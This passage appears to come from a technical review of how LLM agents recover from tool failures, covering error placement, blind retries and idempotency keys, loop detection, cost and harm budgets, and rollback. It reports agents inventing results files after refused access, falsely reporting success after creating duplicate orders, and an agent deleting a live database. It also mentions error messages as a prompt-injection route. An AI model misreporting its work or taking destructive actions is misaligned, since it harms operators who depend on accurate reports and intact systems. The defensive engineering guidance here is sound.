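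Woo and colleagues therefore tested keeping the failed call and putting the note and guidance in a new user message after it. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95 per cent of unrecoverable errors with the ordinary tool message, 2 per cent when they deleted the failed call, and 100 per cent with the new message. For models other than Llama, keeping the failed call made almost no difference on average, though Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse. On failures inserted into records of real coding sessions, the new message raised the share of correct next actions by 34.4 percentage points over the ordinary tool message for both models tested.

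The way an error is delivered can matter this much because a failure affects the agent only through its context, which includes each message's position and role as well as its words. Training presents user messages as requests to act on and tool messages as data, which may be why the same words have different effects in different roles. The experiments show that the structure of the conversation affects the agent's behavior, but they don't show what happens inside the model.

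### From the next action to the whole task

Reacting better to one error doesn't always lead to a better result. Woo and colleagues built the new-message form into an inference engine, the program that runs the model, and tested it on two benchmarks. One of them, ToolMaze, gives the agent tasks in which a tool may fail at one point, either temporarily or permanently. On tasks with such a failure, the success rate rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion.

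For the smaller models, nearly all of the gain came from transient faults, where success rose from 2.7 to 28.3 per cent. With permanent faults, the agent couldn't finish the task, so success meant that it stopped calling tools after the failure. That rate rose only from 48.3 to 51.0 per cent.

The new form made no measurable difference on the other benchmark, Loud/Quiet, from *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*. Scores changed by −1.1 points for the smaller models and +0.5 for the larger ones. ToolMaze scores how the agent handles the failure, while Loud/Quiet compares the final state of a multi-step task with the correct state, and correcting a single step may not change the final state. The engine also gave no guidance when a tool was missing, because it classified that error as ambiguous.

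The engine had to infer the kind of error from its wording. On ToolMaze it attached the right guidance to 29.8 per cent of the errors, the wrong guidance to 3.9 per cent and none to the rest. A harness that was given the exact kind of every fault scored 16.8 points higher with the smaller models and 18.5 points higher with the larger ones, even though it left its guidance in the tool message. Operators would probably gain more from labelling errors correctly than from changing where they appear.

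The effect on stopping was clearest in a small test with a coding agent. The agent had to fetch data from a service that always refused access, so any results file it wrote was invented. With the new form, it reported the refusal in all 12 runs after a single request and never wrote a file. Without the new form, Qwen3-8B reported the problem in 67 per cent of runs and invented a file in 33 per cent, while Qwen3-32B did each in 50 per cent.

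These results come from modestly sized open models set to always choose their most probable output, and the controlled experiments used only tools that read data. Larger current models may need less help. The new form also carries a security risk, because an attacker who can write part of an error message could get instructions into a user message, which the model may give more authority than a tool result.

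### When a record of failure invites a repeat

Leaving a failed call in the context is supposed to keep the agent from trying it again. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that it can do the opposite in very small models. Let C be the context before the attempt, a the failing call, o the error that follows it, and π the model's probability of writing a given text. The corrective gain is

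G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, o).

G is positive if the record makes the model less likely to write the failed call again. It was negative on average for all six models tested, which had 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The average was about −1.03 per token (a word or piece of a word), so the odds of writing each token of the failed call rose by a factor of e^1.03, or about 2.8. When Gumaan compared four possible calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

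To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral acknowledgment that the call had been recorded. The failed call's text alone accounted for 83 per cent of the effect, so these models were mostly copying text in their context. An instruction not to repeat failed calls left the probability of a repeat about the same, but replacing the call with a short description of the failure removed 76 per cent of the effect.

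When Qwen2.5-0.5B worked on 24 tasks by itself, 31 per cent of its failed actions exactly repeated an earlier failure. Deleting failed attempts from its context raised this to 80 per cent, because a model that always picks the most probable text produces the same output when given the same context. Preventing the model from writing the exact failed text cut the figure to 8 per cent, but the model solved no more tasks than before.

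The effect seems to occur mostly in small models. On the same measure, Woo and colleagues found an average gain of about 0.5 per token across most of their models. Even in those models, keeping a failed call in the context made the agent more likely to repeat it in about 12 per cent of cases. On balance, an agent like the web shop's should keep its failed calls in the context.

### When the reply gets lost

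Suppose the shop receives and saves the test order, but the connection breaks before its reply reaches the agent. The agent sees a timeout, as it would if the order had never arrived. This failure is called a lost acknowledgment. If the agent makes a blind retry, sending the request again without checking whether the first one succeeded, it creates a second order.

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, tested agents in this situation. They ran each task twice under the same conditions, once normally and once with a fault, to separate agents that can't do a task from agents that can't recover from a fault. Their main measure is

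recovery rate = P(success with the fault | success without it).

The benchmark has 36 workflows in areas such as payments, databases and cloud services. The main study tested 12 of them with two small models (Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B), two agent frameworks and three recovery methods, repeating each combination 20 times for a total of 2,880 pairs of runs. The agents succeeded in 83.5 per cent of normal runs, but their recovery rate after a lost acknowledgment was only 46.7 per cent. Plain retrying produced duplicates in 53.3 per cent of trials.

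Newer models did no better with plain retrying. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 both completed about 80 per cent of the normal runs. But Gemini 3.8 Flash recovered in only about 21 per cent of the cases it could otherwise handle, and produced duplicates in 65.6 per cent of trials. GLM-5.2 recovered in only about 22 per cent of such cases, and produced duplicates in 51.2 per cent of trials.

One remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the client attaches to a request. The server stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the server returns the stored result instead of carrying out the request again. This makes creating an order idempotent, meaning it has the same effect whether the request is sent once or several times. Some operations, such as setting the payment timeout to two seconds, are idempotent without a key.

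In the main study, the recovery rate rose from 42.8 to 53.5 per cent with keys, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only three of the 12 workflows used services that recognized the keys, and there the agents always recovered without duplicates. When Sah and colleagues added support for keys to all 12 workflows, the recovery rate of the two newer models rose from 33.2 to 97.2 per cent and the duplicates disappeared.

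Another remedy is to check whether the request took effect before retrying it. Sah and colleagues compared the methods at three points in four of the workflows, using the newer models.

| When the fault struck | Recovery with plain retrying | Recovery with keys where supported | Recovery with a check before retrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 77.2 per cent | 77.4 per cent | 76.9 per cent |
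| Halfway through it | 0 per cent | 0 per cent | 25.9 per cent |
| After it, with the reply lost | 43.1 per cent | 46.0 per cent | 75.0 per cent |

An agent can safely retry if nothing has happened yet, and a check is useful if the whole change has gone through. A half-finished change is harder because the agent has to both detect and repair it. All the recoveries in the middle row came from a single workflow.

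Sah and colleagues' evidence on checking before retrying is weaker because it comes from a post hoc evaluation, not their planned main comparison. They also note that 12 workflows is a small number, and that repeating each one 20 times doesn't add new kinds of task. Each run contained only one fault, and the services were simulated.

Agents can do much better when they can check whether an action has already gone through. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) gave nine models tools for looking up most of their earlier actions and told them to carry out each action exactly once. After a lost acknowledgment, the six frontier models produced duplicates in 0.5 per cent of trials. Gemini 3.8 Flash was one of the six, so its high rate of duplicates in UndoBench was probably due in large part to the plain-retry method.

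The harness can undo this caution, because some client software automatically resends a failed request before the model sees any error. When Li added such retries, the share of faulty trials in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72 to 50 per cent.

### A thousand timeouts

Suppose 1,000 calls to create an order timed out, but 300 of them had succeeded. Assume every further call gets through.

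| Method | Extra calls | Duplicate orders |
|---|---|---|
| Blind retry | 1,000 | 300 |
| Check before retry | 1,000 checks and 700 retries | 0 |
| Retry with the same idempotency key | 1,000 | 0 |

Never retrying would also avoid duplicates, but it would leave 700 orders missing. Checking before retrying takes 700 more calls than retrying blindly, although most of the calls in that approach only read data. Using an idempotency key adds no calls, as long as the service supports keys and the client attached one to the first attempt.

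The check prevents all duplicates only if it finds every order that will succeed. Suppose 60 of the 300 orders are still waiting in a queue when the agent looks. The agent finds 240 orders and sends the other 760 again, which creates 60 duplicates. Keys still prevent all of these duplicates, because each delayed request and its retry have the same key.

Li proves that checking alone can't solve this problem unless there is a known limit on how long a request can take. An order that seems to have failed may be lost or only delayed. If it is lost, the agent has to resend it at some point to complete the task. If it is delayed past that point, the agent will have seen exactly the same things as if it were lost, so it will resend the order and create a duplicate.

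The frontier models produced duplicates in 56 per cent of trials where the request was still in transit after the timeout. Waiting works if the maximum delay is short and known. When Li used delays of up to two hours, waiting on the assumption of a one-hour maximum gave the right result in 84 per cent of trials and took about 50 minutes per task. Keys attached by the harness gave the right result in 94 per cent of trials and took a minute and a half per task.

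A key prevents duplicates only if the retry reuses it. In Li's tests with delayed requests, agents that reused the original key created no duplicates in 432 retries. Two agents generated a new key for the retry, and both created a duplicate. If the web shop's agent left the key off 5 per cent of its first attempts, it would create about 15 duplicates among the 300 successful orders. The harness should therefore attach the key and keep it unchanged across retries.

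If the shop doesn't support keys, the agent can put a unique reference in the test order and search for it in the database. It may also have to check with the payment provider, which could have recorded a payment even if the shop never saved the order. If the agent can't check at all, it should report that the outcome is unknown, but agents rarely say so unprompted. In 90 per cent of the trials where Li's agents created a duplicate, they reported that they had completed the task, so a developer would have had no reason to look for the duplicate.

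### Loops in deployed coding agents

An agent that retries when it shouldn't can get stuck in a loop. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents used by thousands of developers at Meta. The signs of a loop included making the same or a similar tool call at least three times in a row, editing the same file repeatedly, and reasoning at length without making progress.

A language model classified 42,920 sessions from five weeks of use and found loops in 5.2 per cent of them. In 14.0 per cent of sessions, some of which also contained loops, agents kept making faulty tool calls or ignored the resulting errors. Newer models did not always loop less. The loop rate was 3.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.2 per cent for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

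One tested remedy, Wink, uses a second language model to read the agent's record at regular intervals while the agent works. If the second model detects a problem, the harness adds a reminder to the agent's context. For example, an agent that keeps reading an unchanged file gets a reminder to use the copy already in its context.

Nanda and colleagues report that agents recovered in 90.9 per cent of sessions with one reminder and 79.1 per cent of those with several. For loops, the figures were 94.3 and 73.8 per cent. These rates are hard to interpret because another language model judged the recoveries and the figures include no comparison with similar agents that got no reminder. Some agents had already recovered before the reminder arrived.

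In a 15-day trial, Nanda and colleagues switched Wink on for half of the traffic and compared the two halves. With Wink, 5.07 per cent of tool calls failed, compared with 5.29 per cent without it. Agents also used 5.3 per cent fewer tokens per session, and developers had to step in 4.2 per cent less often. These improvements are far smaller than one might expect from a recovery rate of 90 per cent. Among the failed recoveries the team examined, the most common reason was that the agent ignored the reminder.

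### Choosing the next step

After each call, the agent can go through these steps in order and follow the first that applies:

1. If the result looks normal, compare it with the expected one, and carry on only if they match.
2. If the service refused permission, stop and report it.
3. If the call may have changed something and the outcome is unclear, send it again with the same idempotency key. Without a key, look for the effect first, allowing time for a delayed request. If neither is possible, report the outcome as unknown.
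4. If the message shows what was wrong with the call, correct that and nothing else, then call again.
5. If the fault should pass by itself, wait and repeat the call, up to the operator's limit on retries.
6. In all other cases, find out more before calling again.

An operator can look for these signs in the log that the agent didn't follow the steps:

- The agent makes the same call several times in a row and gets the same error.
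- After a refusal, the agent uses another tool to get the same effect.
- A second request to create an order follows a timeout, with no key and no search for the first order.
- Two requests for the same order have different keys.
- After an error about one argument, the agent changes another.
- The final report claims success, although the agent never found out what happened to a request that timed out.

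## Setting limits on attempts, cost and harm

If the operator of the web shop's agent allows five retries after a temporary fault, the agent can't repeat a call forever. But the retry limit doesn't limit what the calls cost or how much damage they do. Cost and harm need separate limits, because an action can stay well within one limit and far exceed another.

| Action | Attempts | Money | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
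| Read the order log 400 times | 400 | A few euros in model fees | Almost none |
| Rent twenty large servers to reproduce the fault | 1 | Hundreds of euros a day | Almost none |
| Delete the orders database | 1 | Nothing | Severe |

An attempt budget limits the number of tries, tool calls or steps. A cost budget limits the total expense or harm, however many actions the agent takes. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes an agent's internal budget, mainly the tokens the model generates, from its external budget, such as the money, time and warehouse space its actions use up. Money is easy to track because the hosting company sends a bill, but harm such as a colleague's lost test doesn't appear on any bill, so it is much harder to track.

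### Constrained decision processes

The usual mathematical model of a cost budget is the constrained Markov decision process. After each action, the agent receives a cost C as well as a reward R. It should earn as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost within a budget δ:

maximize E[R₁ + … + R_T], subject to E[C₁ + … + C_T] ≤ δ

After step t, the remaining budget is

Bₜ = δ − (C₁ + … + Cₜ).

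Suppose the web shop's team accepts 30 minutes of lost work per session. If the agent's new timeout makes a tester lose five minutes, 25 minutes remain. The agent then can't do a restart that would probably make a colleague lose two hours, however likely it is to repair the orders. Krakovna and colleagues instead subtract a side-effect penalty from the reward, so a large enough reward could still justify the restart.

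However, the budget limits only the average loss per session, so it can allow rare but disastrous losses. If one session in 100 loses 2,000 minutes of work and the others lose none, the average is 20 minutes, which is within the budget.

### Following a cost budget with fixed weights

In-context reinforcement learning trains a network on many tasks so that it can later improve at a new one by reading its own history, while its weights stay fixed. This makes it the closest formal match to a deployed language-model agent. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) adds a cost budget to this training in a method called SCARED.

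The network reads its history and a number for the cost it may still incur, which starts at δ in each episode (one attempt at the task). During training, the program maximizes

Σ E[G(τₖ)] − λ Σ max(E[G_c(τₖ)] − δ, 0).

G(τₖ) is the total reward in episode k and G_c(τₖ) is the total cost. Only episodes that exceed the budget reduce the score, so lowering an episode's cost further once it is within budget does not improve the score. The program raises the penalty weight λ when the highest-cost episode is over budget and lowers it when that episode is under budget.

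In one test, the agent had to find a hidden goal in a grid world while sensing only its own position. Each step onto a hidden obstacle carried a penalty of 1, and in a typical layout 25 of the 81 squares were obstacles. The goals and obstacles were mostly near the center during training but mostly near the edges in the test. The other tests used simulated robots. Two had to reach a goal without distance sensors, and two had to run at speeds they hadn't trained on.

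SCARED's rewards rose and its costs fell from episode to episode. When the stated budget was larger, it took more risks and earned higher rewards, and nearly all episodes stayed within the limit. Two other methods, which updated their weights during the test, behaved the same regardless of the budget.

SCARED has no separate check that an action fits the remaining budget, so it can still choose one that is likely to exceed it. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, added such a check. Several trained predictors estimate the future cost of each possible action a, and the program uses the highest estimate, Q(a). The margin is

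b(a) = Bₜ − Q(a).

If the margin b(a) is negative, the program multiplies the action's weight by e^b(a). With a remaining budget of 3 and a predicted cost of 5, the margin is −2 and the action keeps about 14 per cent of its weight, so the agent can still choose it. The researchers also tried blocking such actions completely, which gave similar results in most of the tests.

In the grid world, this shield raised the average reward per episode from 0.62 to 0.90 and cut the average cost from 1.66 to 0.87. On one of the running robots, it was too cautious, cutting cost by 81 per cent but also reward by 39 per cent. On the two robots that had to reach a goal, its cost was higher than SCARED's at first and fell below it only in the second or third episode, too late to help an agent that has only one session.

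The shield kept the average cost within most of the budgets tested, but it exceeded budgets close to zero, where even a small prediction error could break the limit. This is a serious weakness for a live system, where some harms need a budget of zero. An operator who wants no customer records disclosed should remove the agent's access to them, since a predictor that discourages disclosure may still allow some.

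### Why average cost is a poor measure

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same four researchers, trains a network to imitate records of a teacher program. The teacher explores more when more of its budget remains. Once it has met its first reward or cost, it switches to the best behavior it knows that fits the remaining budget. The network learned more from records with many different budgets than from records with a single large one. In the grid world, training on the single budget lowered the final reward by 0.167 and raised the average cost by about 0.8.

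During the test, an addition called A-Lag makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely. After each episode, it updates the strength λ of this correction:

λₖ₊₁ = λₖ + η (G_c(τₖ) − B₀) / B_max

B₀ is the budget for the episode, B_max is the largest budget in use and η sets the size of the update. The program keeps λ between zero and a fixed maximum. An episode that goes over budget makes the next one more cautious. But λ starts at zero, so the first episode has no correction.

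A-Lag had a lower average cost than plain imitation in all five tests, but a lower final reward in four. In the four robot tests, it still exceeded its budget in about 14 to 18 per cent of episodes. Kwon and colleagues also measured how far each method exceeded the budget, and their results show that average cost can be misleading.

| Robot and method | Episodes over budget | Average overrun in those episodes |
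|---|---|---|
| Ant, plain imitation | 35.6 per cent | 6 |
| Ant, A-Lag | 18.4 per cent | 12 |
| HalfCheetah, plain imitation | 12.3 per cent | 20 |
| HalfCheetah, A-Lag | 15.8 per cent | 13 |

On the Ant robot, A-Lag broke the budget about half as often but by twice as much. On HalfCheetah, it had the lower average cost but broke the budget more often. An operator comparing two agents should therefore look at how often and by how much each one exceeds its limit. If the harm is irreversible, the size of the worst overrun probably matters most.

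### Where the costs come from

All three methods depend on a cost signal that the simulator supplies after every action, and the web shop has no such signal. Moeini and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only where such a signal exists, and that choosing the budget may take expert knowledge.

The simulated agents had also trained on closely related tasks, and in the imitation study they had 10 to 50 episodes per task. The shop's agent may get only one session in an unfamiliar system.

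Before the run, the operator can assign each kind of action a penalty as a rough estimate of the harm it could do. The harness then deducts the penalty from the budget before it carries out the action. Some penalties will be wrong, and the operator has to set a high one for any action that isn't on the list. But this method lets the harness stop a damaging action even when the agent considers it harmless.

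### Telling the agent what it has left

Most research on budgets for language-model agents counts calls or tokens. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, found that agents make poor use of a limit they can't see. On difficult web research questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.8 searches with a limit of 30 and 14.2 with a limit of 100.

Budget Tracker adds a note to the context after every tool result, listing the number of calls used and remaining for each tool. The prompt also includes instructions for adapting to the remaining budget. When at least 70 per cent remains, the agent should search widely, with three to five queries at once. Between 10 and 30 per cent, it should use a single narrow query to settle one fact. Below 10 per cent, it should call a tool only if essential, and if it is still uncertain and can't use a tool, it should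 answer "None".

With a limit of 100 calls per tool, the tracker raised accuracy on the research questions from 12.6 to 14.6 per cent. The effect was much larger for a coding agent using Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 500 software repairs.

| Limit on calls | Repairs solved without the tracker | Repairs solved with the tracker |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36.8 per cent | 55.4 per cent |
| 70 | 63.0 per cent | 70.0 per cent |

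With the limit at 50, both versions averaged about 46 calls, so the tracker didn't help by making the agent work longer. It probably helped because an agent that can see the limit starts the repair in time, while one that can't is often still investigating when the harness stops it. But the tracker combined the count with advice on how to use it, so these results don't show how much the count alone contributed.

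The advice would need changing for a live system. The tracker's note ends with "Make the best use of the available resources", which suits web searches but could encourage an agent to use up its allowance of test orders. An agent with a large remaining budget can reasonably read more widely, but it should be just as careful with writes (actions that change something).

How a budget counts calls also affects what the agent does. *Spend Less, Reason Better* deducts one unit from the budget for each successful tool call and none for a failed one.

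The tool-call limit in *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) would never stop an agent stuck in a loop of errors, although a separate token limit eventually would. Reading a log and deleting a database would each count as one unit.

Token budgets have a similar problem. The prompt in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) reports the tokens left after each step and counts only the agent's own output against the budget. It instructs the agent to save tokens by putting independent calls into one block of code. That is sensible for calls that only read data, but an agent that sends five changes in one block can't read the result of the first before it makes the second.

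### Agents underestimate what they need

An agent that knows how much budget is left may still misjudge how much it needs. Lin and colleagues recorded complete runs by five models, then showed each model its own record up to a certain step and asked it to give a range for the remaining cost or declare the task impossible. On software repairs that eventually succeeded, the range contained the true figure in 6.5 to 44.3 per cent of cases, depending on the model. All five models guessed too low more often than too high.

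The models were also slow to detect failure. After using 60 per cent of the budget in runs that eventually failed, they still rated success as possible more than 70 per cent of the time. Stopping each run as soon as the model predicted that success was impossible would have saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A harness can stop a run on this prediction, but it still needs a fixed limit for the many runs in which the prediction comes late or never.

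### How many calls are enough

In *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs*, Dragic, Rio and Ifrah (2026) measured how accuracy changes with the number of calls. Their agent answered questions about an invented bicycle factory by exploring a network of notes and database tables. It started without knowing the table names, much like an agent on an unfamiliar server. The harness stated the budget at the start and warned the agent when about 80 per cent was gone.

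With a budget of 10 calls, the agent answered 63.6 per cent of 258 questions correctly. Accuracy rose steeply as the budget increased to 30 calls, then leveled off. Over the same range, the number of questions on which the agent used up its budget before choosing to answer fell from 118 to 11, and from 62 to 3 on a smaller set of 148 questions.

The agent averaged about 13 turns when its budget was sufficient, but budgets below 20 calls often cut it off. A limit should therefore be well above the average, since harder questions need many more calls than typical ones.

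The figure of 30 applies to one model and one factory, and all of the agent's tools were read-only. An operator can find the equivalent figure for their own system by running typical tasks on a copy of it with several limits. If performance levels off as the limit rises, more exploration may still help under other conditions. The performance of the research agents that Liu and colleagues tested also leveled off, but it improved again once the agents could see how many calls they had left.

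### The arithmetic of repeated risk

An extra read usually costs little, but each extra write adds to the risk of harm. If every write independently has a probability p of causing serious harm, the chance that n writes cause it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 0.2 per cent, the risk grows as follows.

| Writes | Chance of serious harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 per cent |
| 10 | 2.0 per cent |
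| 80 | 14.8 per cent |
| 1,000 | 86.5 per cent |

The last row could be one long run or 100 sessions of ten writes each. A budget that resets each session therefore doesn't limit the company's total risk, so the operator also needs a weekly or monthly limit across all sessions.

The operator can also start from an acceptable risk ρ and work out the number of writes:

n ≤ ln(1 − ρ) / ln(1 − p).

If each write has a 0.2 per cent chance of causing harm, the agent may make five writes per session while keeping the total risk to at most 1 per cent. The operator usually has to guess the chance of harm per write. Even 1,500 similar writes in a row without harm would only just support the claim, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that it is below 0.2 per cent.

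The writes may not be independent either. If the agent has the wrong database open, all eighty go wrong. In the extreme case, there is a 0.2 per cent chance that all eighty cause harm, and otherwise none do. The expected number of harmful writes is still 0.16, the same as if the writes were independent. An attempt budget still helps, because it stops the agent after ten bad writes instead of eighty.

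### One call can do all the damage

A limit on the number of attempts can't prevent damage done by the first call. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's live database with a single request, so even a limit of one attempt would have allowed it.

Suppose each of eighty small changes has a 0.2 per cent chance of going wrong and takes at most five minutes to repair. The expected loss from all eighty is at most 80 × 0.002 × 5 = 0.8 minutes. A single deletion with a 0.2 per cent chance of causing a 1,800-minute outage has an expected loss of 3.6 minutes, more than four times as much.

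An attempt budget therefore has to be combined with a limit on what a single action can do. If an agent may take n actions and each can do at most m units of damage, the total can't exceed n × m. For the staging database, the harness could run each write inside a transaction, count the rows it changes, and commit it only if the count is at most 20. With a budget of five writes, the agent can then change at most 100 rows. Without a limit on the number of writes, it could split a deletion of 2,000 rows into 100 permitted steps.

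A limit has to be measured in units that match the harm it is meant to prevent. Changing one row in a settings table may switch off payments for every customer, so a limit of 20 rows wouldn't prevent that. A hosting API needs other limits, such as an access token that can't delete anything or a maximum price per order for new servers. Railway, for example, currently delays deletions by 48 hours.

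### Setting the budgets

An operator can set the limits in this order:

1. Divide the agent's actions by what they do and what they act on. A change to staging and the same change to the public shop need separate budgets.
2. For each group, work out the worst that one action could do. If that is unacceptable, remove the permission or reduce what a single action can do.
3. Decide how much harm is acceptable per session and per month, then calculate the number of writes from that.
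4. Set the budget for reading from test runs, high enough that the agent seldom runs out.
5. Set a separate limit on money and time for the whole run.
6. Choose a point for a soft warning, which tells the agent that its budget is running low, and a hard stop, at which the harness refuses further actions in that group.

The numbers below are an invented starting point for the failing orders.

| Action and target | Limit per session | Limit on one action | Soft warning |
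|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs and settings on staging | 60 | 500 lines, no customer details | After 48 |
| Query the staging database | 30 | 50 rows and five seconds | After 24 |
| Send a test order in the provider's test mode | 5 | One item, no customer's address | After 4 |
| Change a setting on staging | 5 | One setting, with the old file saved | After 4 |
| Restart the machine | 0 without approval | The access token doesn't permit it | None |
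| Change anything in the public shop | 0 without approval | The account is read-only | None |
| Model fees for the whole run | 10 euros | 1 euro | At 8 euros |

The agent has sent four test orders: two at the beginning, one after the restart and one to the address in the manual. It would therefore have received its warning and have one order left for a retry. The warning should include the number of orders left and prompt the agent to decide what it most needs to learn from them.

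The harness has to enforce the hard limit on attempts, because an agent can ignore a limit stated in its context. The harness should count every attempt, including failed calls, automatic retries and timed-out requests that may have gone through. Several agents working on the same server need one shared limit, since five agents with five writes each can make 25 writes.

A hard stop can also leave the system in a bad state. Liu and colleagues ended a run as soon as the agent used up its budget for any one tool. This is harmless for web research, but on the staging server it could leave the payment timeout at thirty seconds because the agent had no writes left to change it back. The harness should therefore reserve one write for each change the agent may have to reverse, and let the agent keep reading after its writes run out so that it can report what it found.

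### Budgets that are too tight or too loose

An agent with too few calls has to guess. In the factory test, a budget of 10 calls forced the agent to answer 118 questions before it had finished looking. In the coding test, lowering the limit from 70 calls to 50 cut the success rate from 63.0 to 36.8 per cent when the agent couldn't see the limit. In a live system, a tight budget can also make a bad change more likely, because if checks and changes draw on the same 20 calls, the agent can save calls by skipping the checks. A separate, generous budget for reading removes that incentive.

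An agent with too loose a budget keeps working on tasks it can't finish. If it is only reading, it may just waste tokens, but if it is also changing settings, each new attempt adds risk and makes the original fault harder to find. More calls also don't guarantee better exploration. In *Failing to Explore*, models used large budgets to search near a poor early guess.

The operator can test whether the hard stop comes too early by continuing stopped runs on a copy of the system with twice the budget. If 60 of 100 then succeed, the limit was too tight. If only three do, most of the extra calls would be wasted, and the operator should keep the limit or lower it. A high success rate in this test is enough to justify a larger budget for reads. Before allowing more writes, the operator also has to recalculate the risk, because success on a copy doesn't make a write to the real system any safer.

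## Undoing a failed attempt

A budget limits the damage an agent's failed attempts can do, but it doesn't undo that damage. To undo it, the harness needs a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the environment's state, and a rollback, which restores the copy after a failed attempt. This makes a live system more like a training environment, because the agent can try one repair, go back, and try another from the same starting point.

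Restoring a checkpoint undoes only the changes the checkpoint covers. Restoring the web shop's server doesn't change the payment provider's records or recover the hour the testers spent waiting. It also erases any work colleagues have done on the server since the checkpoint.

### Restoring, reversing and compensating

Methods that estimate reversibility only predict whether an action can be undone. Undoing it can mean restoring a saved state, applying an inverse operation, or compensating for an effect that remains.

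| Method | Example in the web shop | What it needs | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore a saved state | Load this morning's copy of the orders database | A complete copy from before the change | Every effect outside the copy |
| Apply an inverse operation | Set the payment timeout from 30 seconds back to 2 | A record of the old value | Whatever happened while the change was in force |
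| Compensate | Refund a customer for a mistaken order | Someone who can make amends | The original effect, and the refund beside it |

Restoring an earlier state is useful when nobody knows exactly what the agent changed. An inverse operation is better for a single known change on a system that other people are using, because it leaves their work alone. Compensation is for effects that have already reached someone else, and it may not remove all of them. For example, a refund returns a customer's money, but the charge stays on her statement, and she may have been short of cash in the meantime.

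### When a repair makes things worse

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that repair cloud services without human help. The agents work on Kubernetes, software that runs a company's programs across many machines. Under their central rule, transactional no-regression, a repair may stay in place only if the service is no worse afterwards.

STRATUS has four agents. The detection agent notices a failure and the diagnosis agent looks for its cause, and both have read-only access. The mitigation agent plans and carries out repairs, and the undo agent reverses the ones that fail. Ordinary software controls which agent runs next.

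The rule needs a number for how bad things are, so Chen and colleagues define the severity of a state s as

μ(s) = w₁ · |A| + w₂ · |V| + w₃ · |L|.

|A| is the number of active alerts, |V| is the number of broken service agreements (such as a promised response time), and |L| is the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w are positive, and a total outage has infinite severity.

In one of their examples, the mitigation agent installs a faulty version of a program:

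1. The severity is 15. The mitigation agent records the current state and takes a lock, so that no other agent can change anything.
2. It stops the running copies of the program, installs the new version and starts three copies. The severity rises to 24 and then to 30.
3. It compares 30 with 15 and aborts the repair.
4. The undo agent works through a stack, a list of the changes that also holds the earlier state of each changed object. It reverses the latest change first.
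5. The severity is 15 again, and the agents can try another plan.

The guarantee assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time, that the undo restores the earlier state exactly, and that a repair contains a limited number of commands (20 in practice). Reading changes nothing, a repair that is kept doesn't raise the severity, and an aborted repair returns the system to its earlier state. The severity is therefore never above its starting level once a repair has finished.

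The severity can go much higher during a repair. Chen and colleagues call the values 24 and 30 hidden because the other agents don't see them, but the people using the service would notice. The rule also depends on what the severity measures. If no alert covers missing orders, a repair that loses a few can pass.

STRATUS blocks any action that has no corresponding undo action. It also replaces some destructive actions with milder ones, for example by moving a file to a backup volume when the agent tries to delete it. Chen and colleagues concede that changes inside applications and contact with outside services are still hard to undo perfectly. The web shop would also violate their first assumption, because the lock stops STRATUS's own agents but not a colleague typing commands in another window.

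They tested three versions of the system with GPT-4o on two sets of simulated failures.

| Version | AIOpsLab, 13 problems | ITBench, 18 problems |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 15.4 per cent | 11.1 per cent |
| Retries without undo | 23.1 per cent | 50.0 per cent |
| Retries with undo | 69.2 per cent | 50.0 per cent |

On AIOpsLab, STRATUS solved nine problems with undo and three without it. It retried at least once on more than 80 per cent of the problems and at least five times on more than 30 per cent. Without undo, retrying solved only one more problem than a single attempt, because each new repair started with the last one's failed changes still in place.

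On ITBench, undo made no difference to the success rate. In eight of the problems, the agent could clear the alerts by restarting the failing programs, because a restart removed the benchmark's artificial faults. It wouldn't fix a wrong setting in a real system. Undo seems to matter mainly when failed attempts leave lasting damage. Even the AIOpsLab result comes from 13 problems and an old model, and the success rate on those problems ranged from 33.3 to 69.2 per cent depending on the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is.

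An agent also has to detect that a repair failed before it can undo it. In one AIOpsLab problem, every program appeared to be running normally, yet 115 of 117 test requests failed. STRATUS therefore checks the alerts, the state of the programs and the results of a batch of simulated requests before it treats a failure as repaired. The web shop's agent should likewise send a test order after a repair, even if the order program's status is "running".

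### Going back part of the way

An agent whose attempt has failed can continue from the damaged state, start over, or return to some point in between. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared these options on MettleBench, 82 engineering tasks they adapted from existing benchmarks. Each task has 5 to 12 requirements in a fixed order. When the agent submits its work, a program reports only the first unmet requirement, and the run ends after five rejections in a row on the same requirement.

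AgentRewind saves a checkpoint each time the model makes a decision:

dₜ = (cₜ, sₜ)

Each checkpoint stores the context cₜ and the state of the files sₜ. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a short memory of what it tried. The harness restores the context and files from that checkpoint, then adds the memory to the context.

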